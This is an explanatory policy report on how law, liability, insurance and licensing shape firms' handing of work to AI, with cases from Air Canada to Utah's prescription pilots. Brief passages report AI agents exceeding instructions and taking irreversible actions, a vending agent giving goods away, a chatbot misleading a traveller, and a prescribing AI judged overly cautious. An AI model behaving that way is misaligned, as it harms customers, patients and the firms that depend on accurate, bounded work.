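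### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that bars the state from granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI. Both laws cover other nonhuman entities as well as AI, and both were partly a response to campaigns to give rivers and ecosystems legal rights.

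Such bans do little to stop AI from running companies. In Bayern's scheme the legal person is the LLC, and the software only determines what the LLC does. An Idaho judge could agree that the software has no rights and still enforce a contract the software signed in the company's name. Delaware's AIC would work the same way, since the draft gives legal standing to the company, not the agent.

Legislators who want to keep AI out of management roles have to ban it from them directly. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to deny AI personhood and to bar it from serving as an officer, director or manager of any company. Such a ban would not settle how much a human director may delegate to AI, or whether Ohio could apply the ban to a company formed in Delaware, given the internal affairs doctrine.

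### Assets to seize or a person to punish

Milei and Delaware's officials both argue that an AI-run company would give the law something to act against. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) develops this argument furthest. It starts from the practical problem that one task may involve dozens of copies of several developers' models, many of which disappear when the task ends. If something goes wrong, a court may be unable to tell which AI did it or who sent it.

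One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. Each A-corp would have its own secure digital certificate, and an AI's act would count as the company's only if the AI used that certificate or permissions derived from it. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI, which could grant others limited permissions, such as spending up to a set amount on repairs. Every valid contract or payment would then be traceable to a company and its human owners.

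The A-corp is also supposed to restrain the AIs directly. An AI needs money, energy and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp would hold these. Paying damages would reduce these resources, so a capable AI would have a reason to obey the law even if it didn't care about the law itself. It would also have a reason to grant powers only to AIs that share its goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and go out of business, leaving the better organized ones.

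Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law may hold Wal-Mart liable for careless hiring or supervision, but it also needs to punish the employee, who alone knew of the plan and could easily have dropped it. Like Wal-Mart, owners of AI agents will often be unable to foresee or watch everything their agents do.

But the threats that restrain an employee include prison and personal ruin, and critics of Argentina's bill argue that the threat of prosecution has little effect on an algorithm. A court can take from an A-corp only what it still has, and the small AI suppliers in *A brief history of the automated corporation* show how little that may deter. If a fraud would bring in $300,000 and has a one-in-five chance of discovery, the company must stand to lose at least $1.5 million for the expected loss to match the gain. So minimum capital requirements,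 such as Delaware's demand for adequate funding, would matter at least as much as the legal form.

The incentive argument also assumes that AIs have stable, long-term goals. A court judgment next year would do little to deter a managing AI whose task ends on Friday. Arbel and colleagues predict how A-corps would behave after the bad ones had failed, but nobody has run an A-corp yet, and bad ones could do considerable damage before failing.

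The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mainly be useful for crime, and has written that human survival "may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises. LoPucki also expected such companies to move to the places with the loosest rules. Arbel and colleagues think that governments could limit this by requiring AI businesses to become A-corps to get access to things they can't easily do without, such as American markets and computing power. They concede that too few firms would adopt the form voluntarily.

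The two sides disagree less about the memberless company than they seem to, since an A-corp must have a human owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives an example of what could happen without one. An automated tax-filing service whose owner nobody can trace might pay no tax itself, undercut its competitors and gradually take their customers. Fagan would let the first person to gain control of such a system own it, and would offer bounties for capturing systems that aren't worth owning. There would then be someone to tax and sue, but only after the system had operated without an owner for a while.

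### One director among many jurisdictions

The human-director rule is a weak brake on handing company work to AI, mainly because it costs so little to obey. A firm that spends $1 billion a year and pays one director $300,000 adds 0.03% to its costs, and AI could cut its other costs. Small firms can find someone for much less, since some professional nominee directors sit on the boards of hundreds of companies. The rule also has large gaps. A corporation with a human board can move its claims department into an LLC, appoint a second LLC to manage the first and let AI run both, although licensing rules may limit what the new company can do. Bayern observes that a single cooperating human is enough to authorize software to run a company, so an arrangement that looks lawful hardly needs a company with no members.

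Competition between jurisdictions could weaken it further. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies, about a third of its revenue, and Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to state revenues, Spotlight Delaware reported. The Secretary of State would also chair the committee that admits companies to the sandbox. Argentine officials pitch the reform together with low corporate taxes and a promise not to regulate AI. In Critch's scenario, countries have the same motives when they loosen their rules to attract automated firms.

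Yet the race has been slower than the motives suggest. As of the latest reports, neither proposal had become law, and both would keep humans or human-owned companies responsible for some things. Moving a company's legal home changes only the rules for its internal governance, so an insurer formed in Buenos Aires that sells policies in Ohio must still follow Ohio's insurance law.

Large listed corporations will probably have to keep human directors for some time, because American statutes would have to change and LLCs are much less common in public stock markets. The rule keeps a named person at the top whom shareholders can replace and prosecutors can charge. That has some value, but an AI-run firm could comply with very little effort. The Delaware statute requires little more than that a director be human, so legislators who wanted the rule to slow the handover to AI would have to specify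 what a director must do personally and how many companies one person may direct.

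## Does liability for an AI's mistakes hold firms back?

A firm can satisfy the human-director rule by paying one salary, but it may have to pay for every harmful mistake its AI makes. Liability discourages firms from using AI by adding to its cost, so it keeps work with staff only if a firm expects to pay more for these mistakes than it saves with AI.

### Who owes the victim money?

Suppose a claims handler carelessly misreads the policy of the customer with the burst pipe and refuses the claim. Under vicarious liability, a firm is responsible for harm done by people who act on its behalf, so the insurer is liable for the handler's carelessness even if it trained and supervised the handler well. This doctrine fits software badly because software isn't a legal person and can't be careless in the legal sense, so it commits no wrong for which the insurer could be vicariously liable.

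The victim of an AI's mistake may have to prove that the firm itself was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, for example by choosing a poor system, testing it too little or ignoring complaints. If the firm did take reasonable care, the victim could lose, even though the firm would have had to pay for the same mistake by a careless employee. Where the law has this gap, replacing staff with AI reduces the firm's legal risk.

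Contract law fills the gap for the insurer's own customers. The insurer promised to pay for burst pipes, and it breaks that promise whether a person or a program refuses the claim. The customer mostly recovers money the insurer already owed, though many American states allow extra damages if an insurer refuses in bad faith. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no contract with the robot's owner, so they have to rely on other rules.

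Strict liability is responsibility for harm without proof that anyone was careless. Product liability law often applies it to makers of defective goods, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead.

The party liable for an AI's mistake may have arranged for someone else to bear the loss. AI vendors commonly cap what they owe business customers at the fees those customers paid. Firms can also shift losses onto the public. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

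### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after the trip, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of booking the first, but did not get the reduced fare. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a C$200 coupon.

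Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

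The tribunal found the airline itself negligent, so it didn't have to decide whether a firm can be vicariously liable for software. It also left largely open whether a disclaimer would protect a firm. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, and a company that did might do better with the same defense. Moffatt won 15 months after the flights, with screenshots and months of emails as evidence. Many customers would probably have given up or taken the coupon.

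### Agents that act for someone else

Harder cases arise when an AI acts on a firm's behalf, or when the firm that uses it didn't build it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant sued a company whose software screens job applications for employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a claim proceed that Workday had acted as the employers' agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The court didn't find that Workday had discriminated against anyone. But if its reasoning prevails, a vendor whose product takes over part of an employer's work could face the same discrimination suits as the employer.

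A newer case concerns a developer's duties to third parties. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models, including a July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing very capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations.

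Blycha and colleagues think that under existing negligence law, a firm can't defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. A firm has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. Published incidents have shown that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions, so a firm that uses an agent accepts its unpredictability as part of the risk.

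An AI agent that works well in one place may not work well in another. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. After improvements, the system did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A court aware of such cases might expect a firm to test an agent in the conditions where it will work and to monitor it afterward.

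### Europe's rules for defective software

Strict liability will soon apply to software across the EU. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It covers products that first reach the market or enter service in the EU after December 8, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026.

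Many countries will miss the deadline. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, counted only three countries that had put the directive into national law by late summer (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve more with drafts. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4. The directive doesn't impose duties on private companies until a country passes such a law, so victims in late countries will have to sue under older rules for a while.

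Under the directive, victims don't have to prove carelessness. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely, and the company must then disprove it. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. A contract can't limit this liability toward the victim.

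Firms can't easily avoid liability by moving abroad either, because if a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in Europe. A firm that sells somebody else's AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA points out, and so does a firm that develops AI for its own use.

But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Companies can't claim at all. A purely financial loss, a privacy breach or discrimination doesn't trigger liability by itself.

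If an AI system that controls a home's water valve misreads a sensor and floods the kitchen, the family can claim against the system's manufacturer under the directive. If the insurer's AI then wrongly refuses to pay for the floor, the family loses the same amount, but the directive gives it no claim for the refusal. Most mistakes in claims handling, accounting or customer service cost people money without injuring them or damaging property, so the directive, Europe's main new AI liability law, puts little pressure on firms that hand office work to AI.

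Manufacturers also have a defense if they can prove that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. AI developers may try to use this defense for behavior nobody expected, and courts will have to reconcile it with the rule on unexpected behavior. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland plans to keep denying manufacturers this defense. They expect victims to look for the country with the most favorable rules.

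In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have gone further to help people who sue over someone's fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have eased the demands for evidence, let courts order AI providers to hand over information, and presumed causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew the proposal on October 6, 2025, after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree on it.

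Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. The Act is not yet fully in force, which weakens that argument. Gardhouse and colleagues report that its obligations for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

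Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to also cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive exempts manufacturers that never put a product on the market or into service, so it might not help someone harmed by a model that was still in testing.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has taken a narrower approach. Since January 1, 2026, Civil Code section 1714.46, added by Assembly Bill 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

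Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. An insurer couldn't tell a California court that its AI had refused the burst-pipe claim on its own, but it could argue that the refusal didn't cause the mold that later spread through the house. Air Canada's defeat suggests judges would often reject the banned defense even without the ban. The ban may matter more for agents that plan and act for days without instructions, because the argument that they acted alone would sound more convincing.

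The bill's supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

Two Senate bills from 2025 would push federal law in opposite directions. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, if the developers publish certain information about their systems. The professional would then remain the main person to sue. Stanciuc reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

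### A claim that costs $40 or $4

Whichever rule applies, a firm can compare its expected damages with its savings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a claim costs an insurer $40 to handle with staff and $4 with AI, but the AI makes one more error per 1,000 claims. The AI saves $36,000 per 1,000 claims, so the insurer saves money overall unless the extra error costs more than that, including everything the insurer ends up paying because of it.

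| Extra errors per 1,000 claims | Cost of one error | Expected damages per claim | Total cost with AI | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10 | $14 | AI |
| 1 | $40,000 | $40 | $44 | Staff |
| 0.1 | $40,000 | $4 | $8 | AI |

The insurer hands the work to AI if each error costs $10,000 in damages, but keeps its staff if each costs $40,000. At the higher figure, AI becomes much cheaper again if it errs a tenth as often, though a smaller improvement would be enough. AI saves $36 a claim before damages, so at $40,000 an error it is cheaper than staff once it makes fewer than 0.9 extra errors per 1,000 claims.

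Liability therefore holds firms back less as AI improves, because expected damages fall with the error rate. If AI made 0.1 extra errors per 1,000 claims, the cost of an error would have to rise from $40,000 to more than $360,000 for firms to keep the work with staff.

Legislators may see this as a success, since damages are supposed to discourage careless use of AI and reward safer use. But a law that makes firms wait until their AI is reliable doesn't keep people in charge after that.

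The effect also differs between tasks. A firm might let an AI decide claims for spoiled food, where a mistake costs a few hundred dollars, but keep people deciding claims for serious injuries, even if the AI's error rate is the same for both.

### Harm that firms don't pay for

Expected damages also fall when fewer victims collect. Suppose each extra error still costs $40,000, but only one victim in ten sues and wins. The insurer's expected damages are then $4 a claim, the same as with an AI ten times more accurate. The insurer hands the work to the AI, although its customers suffer just as many errors. By the same reckoning, the savings on 23 claims would cover a payment of $812, the amount Air Canada had to pay Moffatt in Canadian dollars.

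Some victims can't collect because the defendant has too little money. Limited liability for AI-run companies makes this problem worse. The European Union's directive allows countries to set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent manufacturers but doesn't require them to.

Others can't show what went wrong. A wrong refusal might come from the underlying model, the vendor's settings, an outdated policy file at the insurer or a message from another company's agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. Developers, vendors and users each hold only part of the information, and agents widen the gaps in what each of them knows. If several companies are liable under the EU directive, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, but only for the kinds of harm the directive covers.

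A disclaimer can remove a customer's legal claim against the firm. For example, a chatbot might display a warning that only the company's written policy is binding. The tribunal in *Moffatt* saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and that reasoning counts against such a warning. In a country where courts enforced the warning, the firm would save money on making the chatbot accurate as well as on staff.

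Liability caps between businesses work differently, because they shift the loss without removing it. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims with AI, pays its vendor $4 per claim and makes 100 extra errors at $40,000 each. It owes customers $4 million. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to the fees paid, the insurer recovers $400,000 and bears $3.6 million, exactly what it saved on staff. With no cap, the vendor would pay the $4 million, but it would have to charge about $40 more per claim to stay in business, and the insurer would go back to its staff. The decision to hand work over therefore often depends less on who pays for the errors than on whether anyone has to pay for them.

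### Should the developer or the professional pay?

Who pays for an AI's mistakes does affect how carefully developers and users behave. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents an economic model of an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between a safe option and a risky one that pays more but harms a client if circumstances are bad. The expert can buy advice from an AI and can pay to check whether it rests on a hallucination, a plausible but false output. The AI's developer can invest in accuracy, but the expert can't see how much.

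In the model, the AI is reliable with probability ρ. Reliable advice is always correct, and unreliable advice is correct half the time, by luck. The advice is therefore correct with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/2, or (1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = 0.8, the AI is right 90% of the time.

If the expert is liable for harm, they have the right incentives to check the advice and choose between the options, but liability then gives the developer no reason to invest in accuracy. If the developer is liable, it invests more in accuracy, but the expert has less reason to check the advice.

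Suppose advice to operate has a 3% chance of causing $100,000 in harm, which would also cost the surgeon $5,000 in reputation. A surgeon who is liable for the harm has an expected loss of $3,150 and might well pay $500 to have the advice checked. If the developer is liable instead, the surgeon's expected loss is only $150, so the $500 check isn't worth buying.

In the model, it is best to make the expert liable only when checking is critical and liability would lead the expert to check. Once the basic technology is accurate enough for the expert to stop checking, it is better to make the developer liable. The best liability rule for an advanced AI may then be one under which nobody reviews its work. That would suit clients if the AI were accurate enough, but it would also remove a reason for keeping people in the process.

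In the model, better AI can lead people to stop checking its work while checking is still worthwhile. Better human checking can lead the developer to invest so much less that the AI becomes less accurate. Developer liability can even reduce the use of AI, because experts expect that they themselves won't check properly and fear for their reputations.

The model describes incentives but doesn't estimate how large they are in any real profession. It does help explain some business behavior, such as Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the company to preventing infringement. It also removes a cost that might have made those customers hesitate.

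### Insurers that exclude AI

Liability usually holds firms back less when they are insured, because they can pay a predictable premium instead of bearing the small risk of a ruinous judgment. When insurers refuse to cover AI, firms bear that risk themselves. Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some policies that cover directors' liability or professional errors.

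Insurers have reason to be wary of AI even if it makes few mistakes on average. A careless claims handler affects only their own cases, but a faulty update to an AI model can affect every claim at every company that uses it. A thousand policyholders might then file claims in the same week.

Blycha and colleagues argue that strict liability for firms that deploy agents would impede the use of agents if those firms could not manage the exposure through insurance or other means. The effect would probably be strongest for firms with substantial assets but without the reserves to absorb a large judgment, since a giant company can insure itself and a company with almost no assets can risk bankruptcy.

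Insurers' exclusions for AI losses may not last. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses from malfunctioning AI tools through a startup called Armilla. As insurers learn how often AI systems fail, they can set premiums for the reliable ones and keep excluding the rest. An insurer might also insist on human review, although that could leave someone who supervises the AI in name only to take the blame for its mistakes.

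### When not using AI becomes careless

Once an AI makes fewer mistakes than people, liability gives firms a reason to replace staff rather than keep them. Suppose the insurer's staff now make one more error per 1,000 claims than the AI, and each error costs $40,000 in damages. A claim handled by staff then costs $40 in staff time and $40 in extra expected damages, compared with $4 for the AI. The extra damages raise the saving from replacing staff from $36 to $76 a claim.

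A court could even treat the refusal to use AI as negligence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. A future court might reason the same way about a hospital that did without a cheap AI that catches drug errors. Professional licensing rules would complicate that argument if they reserved the decision for a human.

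Victims would need good evidence that the AI was safer for the task, and average results might not settle an unusual case. The European Union's directive also gives software makers some protection, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. According to its preamble, the revision will encourage the "roll-out and uptake" of new technologies, including AI, while giving victims the same protection whatever technology harms them.

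### What managers said they would do

The best experimental evidence that legal risk deters firms predates the spread of large language models. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed American managers online in August 2019. Their final sample was 1,245 managers from health care, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees, randomly assigned to five groups of roughly equal size.

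Every group read a short introduction to AI in business. One group then read about a proposed general AI law, another about the agency that regulates its industry, and a third about California's data privacy law. A fourth read a reminder that existing law, including negligence law, applies to AI. The control group read about similar concerns, such as bias and safety, with no mention of regulation. All the managers then said how many business processes, from zero to ten or more, they would adopt AI in during the next year.

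The average answer was about 3.4. Reading about the general AI law reduced it by 0.55, or about 16%. The reminder of existing law reduced it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Information about the industry's own regulator had no statistically significant effect overall. The reductions were mainly among firms with less than $10 million in annual revenue, and none of the texts significantly changed transport managers' answers.

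Managers became more cautious after reading a reminder of legal risks they already faced, which suggests that many had not been giving those risks much weight. Liability is a fairly weak deterrent if managers respond to it only when reminded, although a lawsuit against a competitor might also remind them.

The study measured managers' intentions a few minutes after they had read a paragraph. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the same researchers' summary of the version published in 2022, acknowledges that the study did not measure actual behavior. The managers didn't significantly reduce their planned AI budgets. They planned to shift money toward developing an AI strategy and to hire more managers, so some of the caution may have meant delay and preparation.

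Newer evidence from how companies behave suggests a weaker effect. Lemonade automates more than half of its claims despite the legal risks it describes to investors. JPMorgan responded to the risk of AI agents by announcing that its customers would bear the losses. These companies found ways to manage liability, but such examples are easier to notice than projects that legal departments stopped.

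Researchers could run a better test by comparing how firms' use of AI changed in California and in neighboring states after California's AB 316 took effect in January 2026. The Census Bureau's changes to its survey questions would make the trend in any one state hard to interpret, but they would affect California and its neighbors alike.

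## Which work does the law reserve for licensed people, and is that loosening?

Expected damages fall as AI makes fewer mistakes, but licensing laws exclude software no matter how accurate it is. A license belongs to one person, who has trained and passed exams, owes clients a duty of care, and can lose the license, and often a career, for bad work. Practicing without a license is an offense. AI models can already pass many of the exams, but licensing statutes generally require the applicant to be human.

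A firm that wants AI to do licensed work has three lawful options. It can pay a licensed person to approve the output, ask the regulator for an exemption, or sell something just outside the legal definition of that work, such as legal information instead of legal advice.

Once regulators approve a device or vehicle for a stated use, it may do that job without a licensed person. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides whether to refer the patient. A clinic with no eye specialist can use it on any number of patients.

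Many American states require licenses for at least some of the adjusters who settle insurance claims. Several of them let a preprogrammed computer system settle claims for insured phones and other portable electronics under a licensed adjuster's supervision, but this exception doesn't cover home damage such as burst pipes.

### Prescriptions in Utah

American state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. Utah has gone furthest in testing an alternative. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with a company to temporarily relax or suspend a state rule if the agency that regulates the field also signs. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions. Utah promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract,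 according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

The agreement covers about 190 drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed to the patient. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then renews the prescription or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. It is not allowed to change a dose or handle controlled substances.

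In the first phase of Doctronic's Utah pilot, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors check 10% of them, and in the third they check a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, all from the first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors supported the renewal 97% of the time. The doctors considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

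The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. A doctor and an AI can also agree and both be wrong, for example by missing the same drug interaction. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce needless refusals but could also let through some renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

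A second company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. It then needs more than 99% over the next 1,000, which doctors review after the fact. Doctronic's 91% would fail the first test, and so would 97%, although the two companies handle different drugs and may count disagreements differently.

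Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic trial from the news. In March, 11 of its members asked the state to halt the trial, citing side effects and drug interactions (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to News From The States. It later set up a joint working group with the board. After about three months, officials had heard of no serious safety incidents, but they had no robust evidence of benefits, and outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

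The state has since gone beyond renewals. A trial that runs until October 2027 lets Nolla Health's app write first prescriptions for acne creams. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic trial, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*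 (2026). A company in this position can operate under its contract with the state alone, without a license or device approval.

Even so, every prescription in these trials carries the name and license of a human physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that in the later phases, the physician approves most prescriptions only by setting the protocol that the AI follows. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. The trials therefore relax the rule about who decides but keep a licensed person responsible for the decision. Oskowitz hopes that handing over routine tasks will let doctors manage thousands more patients.

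### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois moved in the opposite direction in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and keep notes. AI may also draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. But it may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with a client, even under supervision. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

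The act therefore requires human involvement in treatment plans and bans AI from conducting the therapy conversation itself, which is most of what a therapist does. A clinic can't comply by having one therapist sign off on 500 chatbot sessions, as it could if the act required only a signature.

The act leaves a gap because it restricts only what counts as therapy, and it exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A company that sells an "AI therapist" in Illinois breaks the law, but a company whose general-purpose chatbot talks with someone about their divorce probably doesn't. People may get much the same conversation from a product with a different label, and no licensed person would then be responsible for it.

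By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots (Ruder 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). A California bill would let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy, its sponsor told Ibarra (2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*). Utah instead passed a law in 2025 that limits how mental health chatbots use personal data and requires them to disclose that they are AI. It had already made a sandbox agreement with ElizaChat for an app that schools can offer to teenagers (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). A company can therefore lawfully offer a service in Utah that could bring fines in Illinois.

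### A law firm in England

England's Solicitors Regulation Authority announced in May 2025 that it had authorized Garfield.Law, which it described as the first AI-driven law firm. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. For £2, its software writes a reminder to the debtor. It then writes a formal demand and prepares the papers for the small claims court. The client must approve each step. The regulator also barred the system from proposing case law, because language models sometimes invent it.

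Garfield's authorization required no new law. England reserves only a few legal activities, such as conducting litigation and arguing in court, and anyone may give general legal advice. It also licenses firms, not just individuals. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything Garfield produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Garfield's co-founder Philip Young, a former litigator, planned to check every document at first and only samples later, which resembles the phases in Utah.

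American states reserve much more. Each state defines the practice of law, usually broadly enough to include advice about a person's particular case, and nearly all forbid nonlawyers to own a share of a law firm. In 2023 the startup DoNotPay planned to have an AI tell a defendant in traffic court what to say, but dropped the plan after its founder said state bar officials had threatened prosecution. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission made the company pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

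Courts have not made these rules easy to avoid. The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to advise people sued over debts in New York, and argued that the right to free speech protected their advice. It won a preliminary order in 2022, but a federal appeals court set the order aside in September 2025. The case concerned human advisers, but a company offering an AI adviser would probably meet the same objections.

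Since 2021, Arizona has licensed law firms with nonlawyer owners, and the AI company Eudia opened one in 2025. The reform lets software companies profit from legal work and reorganize it, but their firms still need lawyers to practice law and can't leave it to software alone.

### The auditor's signature

Lenders and investors value a company's accounts more if an independent auditor has certified them, and the law generally allows only licensed accountants or their firms to do this. In Britain, an audit firm must name a senior statutory auditor, who signs the report in their own name. In the United States, the firm signs the report and must disclose which partner led the audit. In India, only a human chartered accountant can certify financial statements, even if AI has drafted the numbers, because a wrong certificate can bring severe professional and legal consequences (Ravindran, Srividhya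 and colleagues, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, 2026).

The law has barely loosened this reservation for machines, but several American states have made it easier for people to become accountants. Ohio, for instance, passed a law in January 2025 that lets them qualify with a four-year degree and two years' experience instead of a fifth year of study. That eases the shortage of accountants, which is one of the stronger arguments for letting software sign.

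The work leading up to a licensed person's signature can change freely. Ravindran and colleagues report that AI increasingly handles invoice entry, bank reconciliation and tax pre-filling for Indian accountants, who are left largely to validate the results. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (2025) reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they did not formally measure how automated tools, including AI, affected the quality of their audits. The partner who signs an audit may therefore not know whether the tools made it better or worse.

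### Vehicles without a licensed driver

Driving is the licensed activity where governments have gone furthest in removing the requirement for a human. Several American states no longer require a licensed driver in some vehicles and instead regulate the company that runs them. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allows a vehicle to drive with nobody inside and treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offenses. A 2025 law added a requirement for state authorization, which officials can withdraw.

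California grants separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and opening them to the public. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The suspension took all of Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads at once, whereas a taxi company loses only one driver when a driver loses a license. The risk of such a suspension gives a permit holder a strong reason to be careful, perhaps stronger than any single driver has.

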